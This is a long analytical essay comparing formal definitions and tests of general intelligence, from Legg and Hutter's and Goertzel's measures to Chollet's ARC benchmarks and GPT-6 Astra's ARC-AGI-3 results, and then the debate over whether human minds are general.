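Entropy measures how evenly an agent's score is spread across contexts. An agent whose whole score comes from one context has a breadth of 0 bits, while one whose score comes equally from eight contexts has a breadth of 3 bits. Goertzel wanted such a measure to make the distinction between general and narrow AI rigorous.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) Each has one goal and one sensible period for judging performance. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns a moderate reward in all three. The specialist uses one unit of computation and the generalist uses four.

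| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in A, B and C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Universal weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.125) | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Practical weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Practical weights, divided by computation | 0.2 | 0.145 |
| Intellectual breadth, in bits | 0 | 1.49 |

The specialist wins narrowly under the universal weights, loses clearly under the practical ones, and wins again once computation is counted. The agents behave the same way in all three comparisons, so the result changes only because the measures differ in how they weight environments and whether they count computation.

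The specialist scores higher whenever A has more than about 55 percent of the total weight, and A has 57 percent under the universal weights. Under the practical weights, the generalist scores higher as long as it uses less than 2.9 times as much computation as the specialist. An evaluator who was unsure whether A should have 50 or 60 percent of the weight could not say which agent was more intelligent.

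The specialist's first win also depended on its choice of speciality. If it had mastered only C, its universal score would have been 0.125. Deep Blue is in a similar position, because chess is far from one of the simplest environments.

Goertzel's other two measures can rank a weak agent above a stronger one. An agent that scored only 0.01 in each environment would have a breadth of 1.52 bits, slightly more than the generalist's, because breadth depends on how evenly an agent's success is spread, not on how successful it is. If the same agent used a hundredth of a unit of computation, its efficient score would be 1, five times the specialist's. A fair comparison would have to report ability, breadth and computation use together.

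### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter respond that any general-purpose language can imitate any other through an interpreter, a program of fixed length, so changing the language can lengthen the shortest programs by at most the interpreter's length. They concede that this can still change how agents rank. Even a 10-bit interpreter allows a weight to shrink by a factor of 1,024. In the example above, a language that needed 3 bits for A and 1 bit for C would reduce the specialist's universal score to 0.125 and raise the generalist's to 0.5125.

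Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the effect can be arbitrarily large. For any environment, such as chess, one can design a language in which the one-bit program "1" runs it and every other program has to begin with a long row of zeros. Chess then has half of all the possible weight and the other environments have almost none, so Deep Blue would be among the most intelligent agents possible.

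Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They showed that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some language gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a language puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that strategy. They also found languages that push AIXI's score almost to zero by favouring an environment in which AIXI's first move happens to be fatal. They call the measure, which Hutter had helped to devise, "entirely subjective".

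The usual reply is that these languages are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent machines. Legg and Veness report that the only simple language they tried gave sensible results, which stayed much the same after small modifications. They acknowledge that this is a single data point.

The reply would be stronger if someone could say what makes a language natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank languages by how easily other languages can simulate them, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require a short interpreter to and from some standard language, but someone would still have to choose that standard.

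*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a different defence, arguing that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. This is true of predicting a sequence, where the data arrive whatever the predictor believes, but an agent that acts may never collect the data. If its initial weights make it expect disaster from opening a door, it will leave the door shut and never learn what is behind it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers can ease this problem by making AIXI explore more. This would improve the agent, but the weights in the measure would be just as arbitrary.

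### Whether simplicity is the right weight

Even if everyone agreed on a language, they would still need to explain why simple environments should dominate. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or less.

Hibbard thinks Legg and Hutter may have applied Occam's razor in the wrong place. Shorter programs are better when they are answers, but the programs in this measure are questions, and longer ones are harder and arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard accepts that weights must eventually shrink if the number of environments is infinite and the total is finite, and therefore proposes a finite set with a minimum and a maximum size. Even in a finite set, equal weights would be unsuitable because under certain conditions they give every agent the same score,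 a result related to the "no free lunch" theorems. Finally, Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that they behave somewhat like the physical world. This is close in spirit to Goertzel's practical weights.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they observe that simple and complex things coexist at every scale, from particles and molecules to families and nations. Legg and Hutter could answer that they are testing whether an agent reasons well from limited evidence, and that preferring the simpler hypothesis is part of reasoning well. That is a fair defence of giving simple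 environments some advantage, but a weaker one of halving the weight with each additional bit of complexity, which lets the simplest environments far outweigh the rest.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such sum assumes that success in different environments can be compared and added up. Goertzel's measure depends on this assumption as much as Legg and Hutter's does. His weights do not depend on a programming language, but somebody still has to decide how much success at chess counts relative to success at baking bread.

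### Whether reward can stand for a goal

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in people this interpretation happens internally. The pain of touching a hot stove, for example, arises in the person. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they merged it with the environment to keep the mathematics simple. Goertzel's goal functions separate the goal system from the environment again.

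Goals that do not break down into rewards for single steps pose a harder problem. Someone who has promised never to reveal a secret breaks the promise by revealing it once, no matter how long they kept it before. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with such cases by replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function, which can assign a value to a whole history.

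A drawback of this change is that some utility functions have no best strategy. Suppose an agent gets utility only from its first press of a button, and a first press at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. A best strategy is guaranteed only if the utility function meets a mathematical condition called continuity, which this one violates. The extended theory therefore covers many more goals than the original, but not every goal that can be stated precisely.

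### Goals that form along the way

Weinbaum and Veitas, in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that all these formulas begin with an agent that is already distinct from its environment and already has a goal. They argue that setting a goal sets a problem, whereas general intelligence begins earlier, with finding or forming the problems. They give the example of babies, who learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear. They call this earlier process open-ended intelligence: a system gradually makes sense of its surroundings and so acquires boundaries, goals and values.

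A longer list of goals would not satisfy them. They consider a "universal goal" covering all goals, much as Legg and Hutter's weights cover all environments, but dismiss it as absurd because any action that served some goals would damage others. This objection does not apply to Goertzel's measure, which takes goals separately and averages the results, so an agent never has to pursue them all at once. A person can try to win at cards one day and try to lose to a child the next. Their main point still holds, however, because the tester still chooses all the goals.

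Weinbaum and Veitas make a similar complaint about environments, which in the standard model can respond to the agent only within limits set from the start. They think this leaves out meetings between intelligent agents that do not know each other's goals and whose goals take shape as they interact, as when two strangers start talking and end up founding a company. A defender of the model could put other learning programs inside the environment, which Legg and Hutter's set of environments allows, but the reward for the agent under test would still follow a rule fixed in advance.

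Legg and Hutter generally answer objections about consciousness, creativity and the like by saying that such qualities matter to them only if they affect performance. They could treat goal formation the same way. An agent's score would rise if looking for interesting problems made it better at solving the ones it met later. But an agent that ignored the rewards on offer and pursued its own projects would score badly, however inventive the projects were. Legg and Hutter say that intelligence without an objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequence, but this agent has objectives, and an observer could see it pursue them.

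Weinbaum and Veitas offer no score of their own. They admit that the fewer assumptions one makes, the harder it is to make the concept concrete and formal, and they present open-ended intelligence as a complement to the usual definition. A researcher could try to combine the two by scoring each system on the goals it has formed for itself, but a system that had only ever formed the goal of counting to ten would get a perfect score for doing so.

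## Coping with what the designers did not foresee

A system may score well across many environments because it can work out unfamiliar tasks for itself, or because its developers knew which tasks were coming and prepared it for each one. Only the first kind of system meets Goertzel's requirements about unforeseen situations and transfer, and researchers cannot tell the two kinds apart from scores on familiar tasks.

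*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. When the company let the public play against it, people well below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to win. The program could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

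### How developers can buy skill

People often infer intelligence from skill, and this is fair for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and can probably learn other things the same way. Deep Blue did not acquire its skill that way, so we can infer little from its chess about what else it could learn.

Chollet argues that one way developers can give a machine skill is to put their own knowledge into it. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program, the program will be useless on a different kind of puzzle.

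The other way is to add training data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to any new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play extremely well. It would generalise slightly, since the most similar stored situation is often a good guide. But more data from this game would not make it any better at learning another.

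Testing a system on more tasks does not solve the problem if the developers know the tasks beforehand, because they can train or program it for each one.

### New to the system or new to its developers

Chollet uses the term system-centric generalisation for a system's ability to cope with situations it has not met before, regardless of what its developers knew. A self-driving car shows this if it copes with ice for the first time by following rules an engineer wrote for icy roads. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter, because the situation must also be new to the developers. Goertzel's requirement is of this kind, since it concerns situations that a system's creators did not anticipate.

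The distinction between foreseen and unforeseen tasks is less clear for language models, because no engineer has read all the text they are trained on. A puzzle could be new to everyone at the company and still be in the training data. A tester therefore has to keep the tasks from the developers and out of the training data.

Chollet also sorts generalisation into degrees.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
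|---|---|---|
| None | Situations that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
| Local, or robustness | New cases of a known task, after many examples | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad, or flexibility | A wide family of related tasks, including unforeseen situations, without further human help | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
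| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Humans |

Chollet uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks and domains of human experience. In 2019 he thought that deep learning had achieved only local generalisation, and that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalisation. The boundaries between these levels are not sharp, because someone has to decide which tasks are related and which are entirely new.

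### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill instead of how much skill it has. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilful is, by this measure, more intelligent.

Chollet's formal definition separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner studies a task and writes a "skill program" for it, which is then evaluated without the learner's help. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games would be a learner, and a finished chess network would be one of its skill programs. Chollet attributes intelligence to the process that made the program, rather than to the skilled program itself.

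Each task contributes the following amount to the learner's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the courses that training might take, so a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets partial credit. He then averages over all the tasks in a chosen range. The value of a task reflects how much the evaluator cares about it and puts scores from different tasks on a common scale.

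Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the learner already contained before training, so knowledge unrelated to the task barely counts. Experience is the relevant information that the learner receives and has not yet absorbed. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a 100-step course, only those ten count as experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them all.

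Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training data and the learner's built-in knowledge do not supply. To calculate it, Chollet takes the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, together with the learner's initial state, and measures how much more information is needed to turn them into an adequate solution. The difficulty is zero if that program already passes the evaluation.

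In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two points on a number line: −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule that numbers above zero are true is very short and fits both points, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Legg and Hutter's measure favours agents that try the simplest explanation first, but Chollet thinks that preparing for surprises means keeping information that past situations did not require.

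Suppose three learners reach the same skill at one task, with value and skill both set at 1.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Prepared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Contribution | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because it needed the same information several times. The prepared system needed little practice, but its developers had built in most of the solution, which left little for it to generalise. A test of skill alone would have ranked all three equally.

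Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which are uncomputable for the same reasons as Legg and Hutter's measure. They also depend on the choice of programming language, which is why Michael Timothy Bennett, in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls both measures highly subjective. Bennett also complains that both equate simplicity with generality. This seems unfair to Chollet, who uses the example of the points on a line to argue the opposite.

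Chollet presents the definition as a guide for designing tests and does not claim that it is the only valid one. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The formula also leaves out computing time, energy and the risks a learner takes while practising, all of which Chollet says other definitions could include.

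### Wang's adaptation and Bennett's artificial scientist

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This implies three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing power. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. It is also open, which means that what people tell it or ask it to do can have any content, even content that conflicts with its beliefs or exceeds its skills.

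Wang adds that "adaptation refers to the attempt, not the consequence". A system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour based on past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in computers. Fixed ability often works better than intelligence in stable surroundings, and neither works in completely unpredictable ones.

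Intelligence still comes in degrees. According to Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, one system is more intelligent than another if, other things being equal, it adapts faster, accepts more forms of information or uses its resources more efficiently. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight, which would better match how people talk about animals and human experts. This seems reasonable, since few people would call an animal clever for constantly changing its behaviour if the changes never helped.

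Bennett builds on Wang's definition but sets a much higher bar for AGI, which must be an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human one. It would have to decide what matters, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus more. The comparison covers the software, hardware and environment together, because the same software can succeed on one machine and fail on another. It also accounts for how much data and energy the system uses.

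Wang's, Chollet's and Bennett's definitions disagree about some fairly simple cases. A household robot might accept any request and keep revising its methods, but learn so slowly that it never manages to cook a meal. It could count as general under Wang's definition, since his online introduction lists "can try to solve all representable problems" as one meaning of "general". The robot would score zero for cooking under Chollet's formula, and it would fall far short of Bennett's standard, a human scientist.

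A machine might master any unfamiliar game in a dozen moves, but need a warehouse full of computers and a week of thinking for each move. It would score well by Chollet's formula, which leaves out computation. Wang would object that it was not working under time pressure, and Bennett would count the energy against it.

Suppose developers put so much scientific knowledge into a machine that it could do everything a human scientist does, including running new experiments, with little left to learn. It would pass Bennett's comparison of tasks. Chollet's formula would divide its skill by very large priors and give it a low score. Wang would call it intelligent only to the extent that it still changed with experience.

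By Bennett's standard, today's systems are not yet general. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes AI as a general-purpose technology for science, but finds human scientists still superior in flexibility, physical grounding, practical understanding of experiments, and the ability to tell important questions from merely tractable ones. AI systems also do things that no human scientist can. Because neither can do all of the other's tasks, Bennett's comparison does not rank one above the other.

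### From ARC to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published a test along with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each task gives about three examples of a rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to infer the rule and draw the answer for a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them.

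To make the comparison with people fair, he tried to rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. This includes expecting objects to persist, recognising that some things pursue goals, counting small numbers and understanding basic geometry. The tasks use no words or learned symbols.

Machines did poorly on these tasks for years. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by brute-force search, and the best in 2024 reached 53.5 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

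Private tasks turned out to be only a partial defence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although nobody had told it the colour code or mentioned ARC.

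ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation made the private ones harder and deliberately different.

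The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a system that tries everything will eventually win some levels by luck. Thinking does not count as an action. The foundation divides a human benchmark by the AI's number of actions and squares the result, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the benchmark gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the foundation limits the credit for beating the benchmark.

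Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation set the benchmark at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It kept a game only if at least two people had finished all of it. The statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. But the benchmark leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is a harder standard than an average player's performance.

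### GPT-6 Astra's results

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Later models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in another that kept its reasoning state between requests. The foundation gives the details in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run with the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they have understood how a game works.

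Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and for predicting how the guards would patrol.

These results are strong evidence of developer-aware generalisation, because the 55 games behind the headline scores were not public. But counting actions measures only how much experience a player needs within a game, and Chollet's formula also includes what the player knew beforehand. The games require only core knowledge, but players can use more, and Astra's shorthand probably comes partly from the mathematics and computer code in its training. Human players also use their schooling, though they have read far less text. Developers might also train a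 model on thousands of imitation games, which the foundation acknowledges can raise scores without improving anything else.

Astra also did much worse than people on the kinds of efficiency that Chollet left out. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation estimated that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

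### Which setup counts

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure and says that the model "saturates" the test. Buntz (2026), in the trade publication *R&D World*, leads with the lower one. The software writer Simon Willison reported both and noted that Anthropic's rival model Fable 5 did not yet have a published result.

In the standard setup, every company's model works through the same interface. The model sees the game, replies with an action, and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses long sessions. The choice of setup mattered far more than how much reasoning the testers told Astra to do.

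| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The foundation's original policy excluded special software, or "harnesses", from its official leaderboard, because a clever harness may contain its designer's intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize's first milestone award of 2026 went to a similar system, a small open model that treats each game as a coding problem.

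This objection hardly applies to the adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. It is a general way of managing memory, and it gives the model something human players already have. A person who had to leave the room after every move and came back remembering only a page of notes would also play worse. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper itself predicted that companies would build the most general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they did with step-by-step reasoning.

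There is still a case for the standard figure, because the shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and outsiders can read the notes but not the hidden reasoning. ARC Prize, which now publishes both kinds of result, also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This argument is weaker, since it is unclear why a general intelligence should have to do without its own memory. The lower figure, which is still more than a hundred times the best score at launch, is better for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one is a better guide to whether it can learn unfamiliar games.

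### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that failed at simple games most people could learn would not meet this definition, but one that mastered them might still fail at other skills. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end. The player never has to handle a real object, deal with another person or work on something for months. Nothing changes until the player moves, so the games also do not test Wang's condition of working in real time.

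The games also don't test much transfer. A player can use what it learned on early levels later in the same game, but the designers tried to make the games as different from one another as possible. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. This is a good way to ensure novelty, but it makes it hard to see whether learning one game helps with the next.

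A sceptic might say that the foundation replaces its test whenever machines pass it. Researchers have long complained of an "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as intelligent once a computer has it. Chollet's answer in 2019 was that skill at one particular task never demonstrated intelligence, so nobody had changed the standard. The foundation also said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. But its failed prediction about efficiency should count somewhat against it, because it had identified a specific weakness that it expected to last, and Astra no longer had that weakness within six months.

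### Goertzel's 2023 assessment of language models

In September 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, Goertzel argued that language models were still narrow, but that people did not notice because the models' range of abilities was so wide compared with any one person's. He called them "closed-scope" systems and said they could do many of the tasks that people had demonstrated on the internet, but could not generalise to very different contexts. He also thought that they were limited in multi-step reasoning, poor at modelling the world and lacking in fundamental creativity. He concluded that improving them gradually was not a practical route to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power.

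Several of these weaknesses have since shrunk or disappeared. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. Such work requires long chains of reasoning and at least some of what people usually mean by creativity. Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can build a working model of an unfamiliar but small and orderly world.

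The claim about closed scope is harder to judge. No solutions to the open problems or the private games were online, so if the scope consists of particular tasks, Astra has gone beyond it. Goertzel could reply that proofs and puzzle games are familiar kinds of task, with many examples online. The claim would then hold, but only because categories that broad exclude very little.

In its April 2026 paper, before Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation argued instead that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. Astra's success at wordless games with unknown rules casts some doubt on whether the first is necessary, though the games still meet the second because they have definite ways to win.

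Whether Goertzel was right about the route depends on what counts as gradual improvement, because his prediction excluded future systems with "radically novel architectural or dynamical elements". The foundation reports that, as of March 2026, even the latest language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without step-by-step reasoning, which supports his view of the models of 2023. But step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting existing models, and companies later trained it into their products, which looks more like gradual improvement than a new kind of design. Bennett's 2025 prediction that models like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty allowed a similar exception, because he had already classed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a hybrid.

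Goertzel's best example of open-ended intelligence was that nobody a hundred years ago had any idea how to do many of the tasks now demonstrated on the internet. People invented the solutions and often the activities too. Neither an open mathematical problem nor a game with a hidden goal tests for this, because a person has already decided what there is to solve.

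## Whether any mind, the human mind included, is general

Goertzel and Monroe accept that no real system can be fully general, because its resources are finite. Some critics start from the same premise and argue that if every mind is specialised, the human mind is too, so people are the wrong model for general intelligence.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The mathematical support for this argument comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern a learner's average performance over every possible problem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a precise version. A learner faces a finite set of inputs, each of which has one of k labels. It sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the others. If every way of assigning labels is equally likely, every learner has the same expected error on the inputs it has not seen, whatever its method:

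expected error = (k − 1) ÷ k

With two labels, the error is one half, the same as tossing a coin. David Wolpert and William Macready published a similar result for search methods in 1997. Averaged over all possible landscapes, no method of looking for the highest point beats any other, as long as none checks the same spot twice.

Suppose a neighbour's porch lamp is either on or off each evening, and a learner who checks the lamp on Monday and Tuesday has to predict Wednesday. There are eight possible patterns over the three evenings, and if all eight are equally likely, any method of prediction is right in four of them. But suppose the neighbour rarely touches the switch, so that the lamp has a 40 percent chance of being on all three evenings and a 40 percent chance of being off all three, while the other six patterns share the remaining 20 percent equally.

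| Prediction for Wednesday | Right if all patterns are equally likely | Right if the neighbour rarely touches the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Tuesday | 50% | 87% |
| Different from Tuesday | 50% | 13% |
| Always off | 50% | 50% |

The theorem is still true in the second case, but its assumption does not fit this lamp.

The assumption is strange because nearly all possible ways of assigning labels have no pattern. A rule that gives one of two labels to each of a million inputs takes a million bits to write out in full, and fewer than one such rule in a thousand can be described in at least eleven fewer bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the assumption absurd for any real situation, since our world is full of structure that a learner can exploit.

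The no free lunch theorem shows that, even in an orderly world, a learner can beat chance only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it meets. It does not prove, as people often claim, that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists or that researchers should stick to particular domains. How much the theorem limits generality depends on how much those problems have in common. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is a bias that helps in both astronomy and plumbing. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure.

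### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the field should give up AGI as its goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, handle objects and think abstractly. The second is that people can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. They call both reasons circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required and left them poor at most other things. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write, so Carlsen is good at chess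 only by human standards.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who treats the human range as the whole range. The chess example is less convincing because it shows that people reach a lower level than machines, whereas generality concerns how many kinds of thing a system can learn. People such as Carlsen can learn chess even though the game did not help their ancestors survive.

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for a definition of AGI. It has to be feasible, meaning somebody could achieve the goal at least in theory. It has to be internally consistent, so that anything that meets it really is general. It also has to be assessable, with a clear measure of progress.

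They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could perform well in all computable environments. They reject a definition based on matching a well-educated adult as inconsistent, because human cognition is not general. Their table of verdicts lists OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", twice. They reject it once as inconsistent, in an entry that credits the wording to a different paper, and once because testing it would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

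The first two verdicts depend on reading "general" as all or nothing. Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if nothing real reaches the top. Generality can be limited in degree without contradiction, as strength can, yet Chollet also fails the consistency test for saying that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). Such a system would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They describe this as closest to Chollet's definition, but reject his use of human performance as the benchmark, because machines that learn by playing against themselves can overtake people without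 imitating them.

The proposal has trouble meeting the third test that Goldfeder and colleagues set. Learning speed has to be measured on some set of tasks, and a system that learns languages quickly may be slow to learn machinery. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which the paper doesn't define. They suggest economic value or social agreement as possible definitions and say the choice hardly affects their argument, but it would affect a system's score, as the choice of weights does in Goertzel's measure. Measuring speed alone also ignores what a system already knew, which Chollet's formula takes into account.

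They argue for specialisation, with the slogan that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, and add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks has almost no energy for each. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers aimed it at that one problem.

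The argument about energy works only if effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. If tasks share structure, learning one can help with many others, as when a child learns to read and then uses reading in every school subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, so they disagree with supporters of AGI about how often it does. GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for the supporters, because the same model learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and helped solve open problems in mathematics, although a specialist might still beat it at protein folding.

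They also argue for specialisation by citing models that send each query to a specialised group of internal parameters. This is a reasonable point about engineering, but Goertzel's requirements concern what a system can achieve, and a system can handle many kinds of task even if it uses specialised groups of parameters to do so.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had made the argument more bluntly on a podcast in late 2025. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, The Decoder's news story about the row that followed, quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of being general is an illusion. He said humans "suck" at chess because their memory is too small to explore the tree of possible moves.

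Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from, but argued that the brain is still general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He wrote that an architecture of this kind could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately such machines. Elon Musk publicly agreed.

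Goldfeder and colleagues deny having confused the two ideas. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and say that even if brains were, people's finite memory, time and attention would let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They have the stronger argument. A cheap home computer with unlimited storage would also be a universal machine, and with unlimited time it could search through every program until it found one that worked. Generality in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish a brain from a home computer. A person with pencil and paper could find a chess engine's moves by working through its program by hand, but each move would take far longer than a lifetime. Any useful comparison between minds has to account for limits on time and storage.

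Hassabis also made an argument that does not depend on unlimited resources. He found it remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

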